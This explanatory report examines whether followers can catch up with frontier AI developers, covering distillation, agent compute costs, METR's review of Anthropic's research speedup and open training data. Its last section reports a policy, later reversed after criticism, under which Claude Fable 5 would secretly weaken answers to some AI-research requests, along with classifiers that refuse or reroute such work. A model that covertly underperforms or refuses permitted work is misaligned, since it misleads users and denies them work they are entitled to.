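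The compute saved by distillation varies widely between tests. Epoch found that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics benchmark. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold. It also expects followers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because a model can't learn everything from copied answers. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, distillation narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it.

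### Matching an old level and passing the current one

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the ECI has come from the United States. Chinese developers got within four months of the frontier at one point but never passed it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds a similar pattern on another index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60.

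Epoch argues that copying innovations and distilling models mainly help followers catch up, and that a developer with little compute has a chance to overtake the leader only if it invents better methods faster. DeepSeek has invented methods, including a more efficient form of attention and a widely used reinforcement learning technique, but it published them, so the leaders can use them too. Even a follower that learned exactly how a new model worked on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months.

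Epoch doubts that companies behind the frontier can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though it doesn't rule it out. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch also expects the gap in capabilities to grow, even with the compute gap unchanged, if frontier companies can run more AI researchers than their rivals.

Having more compute doesn't guarantee a lead either. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, reached the frontier in about two years by spending heavily. It trained Grok 4 with about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations and released it in July 2025. Grok 4's ECI score of 147.4 was almost identical to that of OpenAI's o3, which was three months older. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 with roughly an eighth as much training compute. Both compute figures are speculative, but errors in them are unlikely to account for such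 a large difference.

A short lag gives a follower a better chance the next time somebody finds a new method. A developer that is four months behind but has a strong base model can respond quickly to something like o1, and might even find the next method itself, whereas one that is two years behind has to build the base model first.

Followers may have stayed four months behind because they are good at research, or because the leader keeps showing them what works and selling them a model to learn from. The lag would be the same either way, so it can't be used to infer how fast followers would move on their own. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, followers that are good at research would keep improving at about the same pace, while those that depend on the leader would slow down within a generation or two.

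## Company records: the compute that AI research uses

A follower that downloads a model's weights no longer depends on the leader to keep selling access, but it has to run the model itself. Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up 1.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits each, or 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs about 10 H200s at 4 bits and 20 at 8 bits.

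That only covers storing the weights. Each agent also needs working memory for the text it has read and written so far. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the 4-bit version needs at least two servers, which leaves about 0.86 terabytes for working memory. Many agents can share one copy of the weights, so if each needs 17 gigabytes of working memory, the two servers have room for about 50 agents.

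The table assumes 50 agents per copy and a rent of $2.50 per chip per hour.

| Agents at once | Copies of the model | Chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 16 | $960 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 320 | $19,200 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1,600 | $96,000 |

The number of agents per copy is a guess, and it could be lower because long research tasks use more memory and agents that share chips slow each other down. If each copy ran only 10 agents, 5,000 agents would need 8,000 chips and cost $480,000 a day. Still, a university laboratory could run a few dozen agents for about $350,000 a year, while thousands of agents would cost tens of millions.

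### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI published figures in September 2026 on its researchers' use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher who used them was consuming more than $600 of model time a day at API prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000.

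Most of this growth was recent. In a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, the median is about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. Willison guesses that the jump after June came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model led researchers to use more compute because more of their work was worth handing to it. A follower that receives a better model will probably spend more on compute too.

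A few heavy users account for much of the total. In a group of 100 such researchers, the top ten would use at least $70,000 a day between them, and the next 40 at least $24,000. The whole group would therefore use at least $94,000 a day at OpenAI's API prices, though OpenAI itself presumably pays less.

OpenAI also logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents were still doing less work than the people. If an agent-workday means eight hours of running, 100 researchers would keep about 310 agents busy during office hours. On the assumptions in the table, running them would take seven copies of Kimi K3, or 112 chips, at $6,720 a day. This is far less than $94,000, partly because API prices include a profit and OpenAI's best models probably cost more to run. The gap may also mean that 50 agents per copy is too optimistic. Even so, a follower with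 100 researchers and a moderate budget could probably run as many agents per person as OpenAI does.

A follower would have more trouble supervising the agents than OpenAI does. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, and agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers can step in because they know what a good result looks like and can compare results with the company's earlier experiments. A follower's staff may know less, so the same agents would waste more of the staff's time.

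OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments than before, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August. The company had more compute as well as more agents, so the increase doesn't show what the agents alone achieved.

Chips are useful even when the best model isn't available. After tests in August suggested that Astra might have advanced hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted its use. Help Net Security reports that the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59 percent the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by about 17 percent, which made up for most of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly 22 to 37 percent of the GPUs. OpenAI temporarily lost access to much of its best AI labour, but it could put most of the freed chips to other uses within days. A follower that relies on somebody else's model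 and has few chips would have much less to fall back on if it lost access.

### What a shared model saves its recipient

Running agents takes only part of the compute that AI research uses. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments and other development work. Its later estimates for MiniMax and Zhipu show the same pattern, so it isn't limited to the richest companies.

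Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on research compute for each new model and divides it as OpenAI did in 2024. The final run costs $100 million, and everything before it, including failed experiments, costs $900 million. A follower that receives the weights avoids both costs for that model, so it saves ten times the price of the final run.

But it applies only to the model the follower received. To build a successor at the same scale, the follower again needs experiments and a large training run.

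In METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments took 70 to 90 percent of the budget. If the follower with 310 agents divided its spending the same way, it would spend a total of $22,400 to $67,200 a day, or roughly $8 million to $25 million a year. Many start-ups could afford that. However, NanoGPT is tiny, and experiments on models near the frontier would cost far more.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little reliable information about how much AI was speeding up a leading company's research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's staff survey was small, had coarse questions and provided little evidence either way.

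METR then got much closer access: its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's account of the data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents and about 15 interviews with key staff.

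METR concluded that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier race example also assumed that the leader's pace doubled, and that assumption now looks reasonable for at least one company.

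Anthropic's estimates had been lower. In September it found no sustained doubling. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and of 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to including new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October.

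The estimates contradict each other less than they seem to. METR's interval starts at 1.5, and Anthropic couldn't have used the results of an October training run in September. Part of the disagreement is about whether a high rate over a few months counts as sustained. But METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

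Anthropic moved closer to METR's view within weeks. On 2 November, it amended its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Hyperdimensional quotes Anthropic's statement in the amended version that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

### How much of the speedup a copy would carry

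CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Other causes mattered more in late 2025. For example, Anthropic credited human research with the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, though it kept the details secret.

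METR also heard that AI was mostly assisting researchers, and found that it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Someone who stole Anthropic's best model would therefore have obtained an assistant that made Anthropic's staff, with their own tools and data, about twice as fast. Another group might gain much less from it, though a weak team could gain more in percentage terms if the model supplied skills that Anthropic's staff already had and the team lacked.

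Staff surveys give much larger numbers. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly in informal polls and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

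*My picture of the present in AI* illustrates the second problem. The essay estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress. These figures imply an elasticity of about 0.3 to 0.4, which would turn a twelvefold gain into an overall speedup of 2.1 to 2.6 times. The survey is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, although this calculation applies a rule for small changes to a very large one.

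The amount of code supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that the new code was as useful and concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. AI systems often write longer programs than people do, and even an accurate calculation would measure only researchers' output. By the rule in the previous paragraph, doubling that output would speed up overall progress by 20 to 30 percent.

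### The case against reading too much into it

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgement about what the hidden evidence implies.

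METR lists two weaknesses in the visible evidence. Anthropic's index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. The index may also have grown unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make a return to normal growth look like an acceleration. METR also gives reasons its estimate might be too low, such as further automation of research in the near future.

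Other critics think that money explains much of the change. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, describes sceptics who pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* cites figures from the company's S-1 that support them on the spending. Compute cost 251 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2025 (on sales of $376 million) and 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (on sales of $11.6 billion). Quarterly spending on compute therefore rose from about $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion, or nearly sixfold in 15 months.

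Much of the increase went to serving customers, and Anthropic also had to pay more for scarce chips, so its research compute may have grown by less. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Training compute could still have grown a lot. If it rises fourfold every year, it adds about the same number of ECI points each year, so something else must have sped up progress.

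Chips could still have contributed to the speedup. The AI systems that do research at Anthropic run on inference compute and test their ideas with experimental compute, and METR's statement covers neither. Hyperdimensional says that every frontier laboratory has enormously increased its inference compute since METR's baseline period. METR and its critics may both be right, because AI may have caused most of the speedup and Anthropic may have been able to use so much AI only because it could pay for the chips.

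A follower with a copy of the model but few chips would then receive only part of the benefit that METR attributes to AI. METR found that no input, including experimental compute, seemed likely to stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. That finding offers such a follower little reassurance, because Anthropic was spending billions of dollars a quarter on compute. METR also said it had little confidence in the finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

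### Whether rivals can copy compute multipliers

In a November video for investors, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained the company's advantage. He said Anthropic looks at effective compute, which is its physical computing capacity multiplied by the "compute multipliers" it discovers. A multiplier is an improvement that lets a developer do the same work with less computing. In the example that Willison transcribes, a model needs 100 units of compute to train. With a fourfold multiplier, Anthropic can train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

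A compute multiplier is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Brown said that multipliers build on each other and are "hard to replicate". If Anthropic had 100 units of compute, and fourfold and threefold multipliers that stacked perfectly, it would have the equivalent of 1,200 units. A follower with 10 units and only a twofold multiplier would have the equivalent of 20. Anthropic's lead in chips would be tenfold, but its lead in effective compute would be sixtyfold. If the follower learned all of Anthropic's methods, the lead in effective compute would shrink to tenfold.

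A follower with a copy of the weights would learn the improvements to the network's design, but not the multipliers in the data and training methods. It would need those again to train the next model efficiently.

Brown's claim does not fit well with McCandlish's reason for the redactions. If the methods were hard to copy even from a description, publishing one would hardly give rivals a roadmap. The methods are probably hard to discover but fairly easy to use once known, in which case Anthropic's advantage depends on keeping them secret.

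Anthropic also expects Claude to discover multipliers entirely by itself one day. A rival with an equally capable model and enough chips could then find many of the same ones, unless each discovery depended on several earlier secrets, as Brown says they do.

One of Brown's examples suggests that sharing could weaken another barrier, the difficulty of moving a model to a new kind of chip. Each kind needs its own software, and the move used to take Anthropic dozens of engineers and months. Brown said that this year Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. He was promoting the company's shares, and Anthropic already had years of experience with several kinds of chip. But if an open-weight model could do the same, followers could use whichever chips they could get.

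### Who owns the chips

A developer can lead in AI without owning most of the chips it uses. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, to use its Nvidia chips into 2029. SpaceX's own AI business makes Grok, a competitor to Claude, but SpaceX has plenty of compute and has chosen to rent a large part of it to a rival with better models. SpaceX gains from the rent, while Anthropic gains from the research it does with the chips.

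Renting compute gives a company less secure access than owning it, but more freedom. Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. It has also started buying some of its own chips, through suppliers such as Broadcom, and installing them in rented data centres.

Anthropic's amended S-1 lists $895 billion in commitments through 2045, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*. That averages roughly $108 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic's revenue of $16.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so the company is counting on much higher sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

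Wide sharing of capable models would make this plan riskier. Anthropic has to pay for its compute even if cheap open-weight models push down the price of access. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from consumption, which customers can cut quickly. The same article cites a calculation that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September. A leader with the most compute under contract can therefore be worse off than one with less if it has to share its model or compete with a company that shares its own.

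Cloud firms have less reason to mind who has the best model, because they can rent chips to the leader, to its customers and to followers running downloaded weights. But they also carry a lot of the risk. The Irish Times cites an estimate by the ratings agency Moody's that the five largest have $2.8 trillion in leases, purchase commitments and contracts that don't appear on their balance sheets. They need customers for their data centres, and followers with a good free model but no chips would be natural customers. Some cloud firms also earn money from the leader's sales. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. These three would lose some of that income if customers switched to open-weight models.

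Chip makers also sell to both sides, and a widely shared self-improving model would give more groups a reason to buy chips. Nvidia might get a smaller share of a larger market, because its software is less of an advantage when AI systems can quickly move models between different makers' chips. AMD and the makers of custom chips would gain most from that change, as would Chinese chip makers if their hardware were good enough.

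In early 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset of large AI computing clusters, and China had about 15 percent. Companies owned around 80 percent of the total, up from 40 percent in 2019. These figures are only a rough guide, because the dataset covered just a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity and companies have built a great deal since then. Still, they suggest that if compute determines who gains from a shared model, most of the gains would go to American companies, whichever country the model came from.

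A government with few chips could still benefit. If it held the weights, it could keep using the model after a foreign company closed its account, but not if it relied on rented foreign chips and the owner stopped renting them. With 1,600 chips of its own, it could run all 5,000 agents in the table, but would have none left for their experiments. It would do better to run a few hundred agents and use most of the chips to test their ideas.

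Universities face the same choice on a smaller scale. A laboratory with two servers can run one copy of Kimi K3 and nothing else. If its researchers need agents only occasionally, it makes sense to pay for access to a model by the hour and keep both servers for experiments. Its best opportunities are probably in problems it can test with small models. The search for new attention designs needed about 20,000 GPU hours, which two eight-chip servers could provide in 52 days.

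## Open data and training recipes as a shared starting point

A laboratory with two servers can't retrain a large model, so its results depend heavily on what others have published. Two groups with the same weights and chips may still build successors of very different quality, because the original developer usually withholds a lot. Most obviously, it withholds its training data. It also has tasks for reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a shopping website where an agent has to complete an order and a program checks the result. Its records of failed experiments save its staff from repeating them. If it sells access to the model, it may also be able to see where the model fails customers and which of its suggestions programmers keep.

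Some of this material is expensive. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of training data, each had yearly revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. The laboratories pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions with worked answers, and they buy near-perfect replicas of sites such as Airbnb and Amazon for agents to practise on. Someone who downloads the finished weights benefits from the data behind the current model, but the next model needs new tasks, because a model learns little from tasks it already solves every time.

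### What a fully open release adds

Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes a series of fully open models called Olmo. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first of these models, describes a release that included the training code, all the pretraining text, the measurements logged during training, and more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The release also included tools for finding which text the model saw at each step.

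| What a researcher wants to do | Weights only | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model or train it further | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether a test question was in the training data | No | Yes |
| See how an ability developed during training | Only if the developer saved and shared checkpoints | Yes |
| Change one source of data and repeat the run | No | Yes, with enough compute |
| Learn from experiments the developer abandoned | No | Only those it wrote up |

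Researchers use the material released alongside a model's final weights. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, used checkpoints from successive stages of the later training of several Olmo models, including Olmo 3. The final weights alone would not have been enough to separate the effect of one stage from another.

According to Ai2 (2026), Google has recreated the pretraining run of Olmo 3 7B with its own software and chips, which is a demanding test of whether the pretraining recipe is complete. An open recipe also seems to reduce the staff a run needs. The team behind Marin 32B, another fully open model, reports that one person kept the run going on most days (Google Open Source Blog, *Training Marin 32B*, 2025).

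Fully open models have been somewhat weaker than the best open-weight models of their size, though the difference can be small. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-weight base model scored within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and code. Ai2 ran these tests on its own model, and models of this size are much less capable than frontier models.

When a developer releases weights without a training recipe, outsiders can sometimes work out a missing stage themselves. Developers often don't disclose how they teach models to reason. *How the community trained Gemma to "Think" with Tunix and TPUs* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google competition to teach reasoning to two small Gemma models, with 1 and 2 billion weights, on a very limited compute budget. The competition attracted over 11,000 entrants and more than 300 submissions that Google considered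 high-quality. This worked for small models, but doing the same for a frontier model would take far more compute and many more tasks.

### How much of the progress comes from data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything compute doesn't explain. Millidge claims that much of this algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He points out that Qwen3, an open-weight model family, performs vastly better than the much older Llama 2, even though their design and training set-up are practically the same. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 saw huge amounts of generated mathematics, code and exam questions that closely match the skills people test. Millidge admits he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. He also names exceptions, above all reinforcement learning on problems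 with checkable answers, although that depends on good problems.

Millidge proposed testing his claim by training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of this test. The researchers chose a model recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

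The paper describes the two gains as mostly independent, in which case they should multiply to about 44-fold. But it also reports that the newest recipe and newest data together gave an improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gains therefore seem to overlap more than the paper suggests.

The largest runs in this experiment used about 1/30,000 of the compute that went into GPT-3. Careful text selection matters a lot for small models because they have little capacity, while large models can absorb plenty of mediocre text. The authors add that the main value of newer designs may be that they make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. The experiment also left out generated data and reinforcement learning, and the authors attribute much of the last two years' progress to reinforcement learning. Their result is good evidence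 for Millidge's claim about small pretraining runs but much weaker evidence about frontier models.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which gave the lowest catch-up rate, supports a different reading. It fits a statistical model to the results of more than 200 language models on standard collections of text. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the view that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that a better method has the same effect as more data. If that is right, a shortage of data needn't stop progress.

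In one recent example, Ai2 reports that Olmo Hybrid, which adds a more compact kind of memory to the usual attention, matched Olmo 3 7B on a broad knowledge test after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. In another, Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I* claims that a new design matched an open model with 3 billion weights using a tenth of the compute and data, although Cartesia is a company describing its own work.

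The two readings are easier to reconcile than they seem. Ho and his co-authors scored models on how well they predict text, which probably captures little of the benefit of data that improves coding or exam performance. Their method also counts gains from better text as algorithmic, along with gains from better design. For this reason, Ho calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer in a later article for Epoch AI.

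The disagreement matters to a follower that holds the leader's weights once it starts building a successor. If Millidge is right, the follower lacks most of what made the leader's model good, and would gain more from the leader's data than from its network design. If better methods can substitute for data, the follower could make progress with lower-quality text, perhaps by using the shared model to look for those methods.

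A shared model could also help rebuild the data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in pretraining text look like ones an automated researcher could find by trial and error, filtering the text in a new way, training a small model on it and testing the result. That approach works for text because everyone can start from the same public web pages. There is no comparable public source for a leader's reinforcement-learning tasks or its customers' complaints.

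### Byteification

*Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2026) shows how much a shared starting point can save. Most language models process text as tokens, so they have no direct access to individual letters. Several groups have built models that process bytes, which are roughly single letters in English, but those models have performed worse. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect this is because data and training for ordinary models keep improving, and nobody training a byte-level model from scratch could afford to keep up.

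They converted finished models instead, a process they call byteification. They first froze the main network and used 9.8 billion tokens to train new input and output parts to imitate the original model. They then trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion. The total, 49.1 billion tokens, is under 1 percent of a usual pretraining budget. For comparison, Ai2 trained its previous generation of models on up to 6 trillion tokens, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

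The table gives scores before and after conversion.

| Original model | All tests | Spelling and characters | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 → 69.8 | 66.2 → 78.9 | 68.2 → 60.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 62.3 → 62.5 | 54.3 → 78.1 | 55.3 → 48.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.7 → 59.8 | 57.2 → 81.0 | 35.8 → 30.4 |

All three conversions beat the best earlier byte-level model in the comparison, which averaged 56.5. However, all three got worse at mathematics and at writing correct code on the first attempt, and their gains on character tasks made up for much of this in the averages.

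Nine human researchers from Ai2 and several universities designed the method, so the study is evidence of what a shared model saves its recipients, but not of how well AI systems doing research would use one. The figure of 49.1 billion tokens also excludes the trial runs behind the design and the large sums that other developers had already spent on the original models.

The conversion worked about as well for Qwen3 and Llama 3, which are only open-weight, as it did for Olmo 3. The team didn't need the original training data, because it could supply its own open data. But published checkpoints let the team skip training its byte-level model to follow instructions. It subtracted the weights of the basic Olmo 3 from those of a version trained to follow instructions, which isolated the changes made by that training. After the team added those changes to its byte-level model, the model followed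 instructions about as well as the trained version of Olmo 3.

One control run also bears on the dispute about data, because it showed that the additional training data caused most of the change in both the character and mathematics scores. The team trained the ordinary Olmo 3 on the same data without converting the model to bytes. Its character score rose from 54.3 to 70.7, about two thirds of the gain in the table, and its mathematics score fell to 49.8, which accounts for most of the loss.

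None of the converted models was much better overall than the model it came from. But with their 1 percent, the researchers gave an unusual design a fair trial, which a small group could hardly have done otherwise. They suggest that such trials could identify designs worth training from scratch, and whoever has the most compute would be best placed to do that training.

### Training data from the shared model

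A shared model can also produce training data for its successor. It can write examples, such as textbook passages on a subject that the web covers badly, or attempt a problem many times so that a program can keep only the correct answers. It can also create new tasks, for instance by breaking a working program and writing a test that the repaired version must pass. Training on answers from another developer's model is distillation, sometimes done against that developer's wishes.

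Repeated attempts are useful because a model can often solve a problem some of the time before it can solve it reliably. Minixhofer and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B solved 71.0 percent of a set of short programming problems on a single attempt, but 83.7 percent at least once in 16 attempts. A successor trained on the correct attempts may learn to solve more of these problems on the first try.

The quality of the resulting data depends mostly on the check. Suppose a model makes 8,000 attempts at hard problems and gets 20 percent right, and the check accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. The check then accepts 1,600 correct answers and 640 wrong ones, so 29 percent of the new training data is wrong. On easier problems that the model gets right 80 percent of the time, only 2 percent of the answers accepted by the same check are wrong. So generated data tends to be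 worst for the problems where the model most needs to improve.

This is a smaller problem in mathematics and programming, where computers can check many answers almost perfectly. It is a large problem in choosing research questions or deciding when to abandon a method, the tasks at which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed. A follower with experienced researchers could have them grade the answers, but this would be slow.

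Training on generated data has preserved models' existing abilities fairly well. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a model with 27 billion weights into a byte-level model, partly by training on the model's own output. The conversion took about 1,430 H200 chip-hours, or roughly $3,600 at $2.50 an hour. Scores in mathematics, code and general knowledge barely changed, but scores on Chinese exams and on following instructions without step-by-step reasoning fell by 4 to 6 points. The new model also produces text at a fifth to a quarter of the original's speed.

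Developers also use generated data on a much larger scale. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that Arcee AI, an American start-up, used over 8 trillion generated tokens for an open-weight model that cost about $20 million to train. By the company's figures, the model scored 91.9 on one test of agent tasks, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 93.3, but 76.3 on graduate-level science questions, where Opus scored 89.2. Millidge would expect this pattern, since the company had designed the model for agent tasks, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data because the two models differ in many other ways.

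### Whether a common start leads to similar results

The byteification study offers some evidence on whether shared data makes models more alike. All three models went through the same additional training, which made them similar in the skill it targeted but left almost all their other differences. The largest gap between their character scores fell from 12 points to 3, while the gap in mathematics fell only from 32 to 30. One team did all three conversions, so separate developers making their own choices would probably produce models that differ more.

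Fully open models from independent developers are also close in some areas and further apart in others. *Olmo 3* reports that its 32-billion-weight model and Marin 32B score nearly the same on multiple-choice tests, but Olmo 3 is more than ten points ahead in mathematics and code. Open publication didn't make the two models equal, though Marin's developers can now freely use Olmo 3's data to try to close the gap.

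If followers also rely on the same AI model to choose experiments and generate data, they may become even more alike. They would not necessarily get closer to the leader, which can combine whatever they publish with data and tasks that nobody else has.

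## Cases: access withheld, limited or taken

A developer can sell its best model but try to keep customers from using it for AI research. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which was then the most capable model the public could buy. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few vetted partners. But Fable 5 runs behind extra classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and stop the model from answering some of them.

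### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and apparent attempts at distillation went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users saw a notice whenever this happened. Anthropic treated "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, differently. Its examples of such work were building pretraining software, getting many chips to train one model together, and designing AI chips.

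*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original policy from the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. Under this policy, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling users, by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Those requests could still be an important part of a rival's work. If those organisations sent 1 percent of all requests, about 3 percent of their requests would get weakened answers, probably including many that mattered most for training a new model.

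Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason and a contractual reason for the technical limit. The company was concerned about speeding up developers whose models pose similar risks to its own but may lack similar safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and a technical limit works even on companies that ignore the terms.

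Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limit only after it changed its mind. Customers can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Hiding the limit therefore let the company release the model sooner. A hidden safeguard can also be narrower and affect fewer innocent requests, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

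Researchers objected within hours. A researcher whose experiment failed couldn't tell whether the idea was bad or Fable 5 had deliberately given poor advice. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world for his own work. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology.

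Others objected to the limit itself. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect thought Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows science down. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes both Neyshabur and Ball. Many of the critics build models themselves and had an interest in full access. But their complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on that interest, and Anthropic accepted the complaint.

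On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. It revised the system card on 11 June. A visible classifier has to be broader to be robust, so the company warned of more false alarms. Its visible biology classifier had already produced some bad ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a user to the older model.

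### The rule since June

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, as it stood in October 2026, still applies the limit on AI research to both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The limit covers "a narrow set" of tasks, such as building the systems that spread training over many chips, designing AI chips, and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation switches to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

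Anthropic charges for a refusal in this category even if the model hasn't written anything. The company says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for hacking requests that are refused before the model writes anything. The classifiers also check files and web pages that the model reads, so they can block a request because of something the user never typed.

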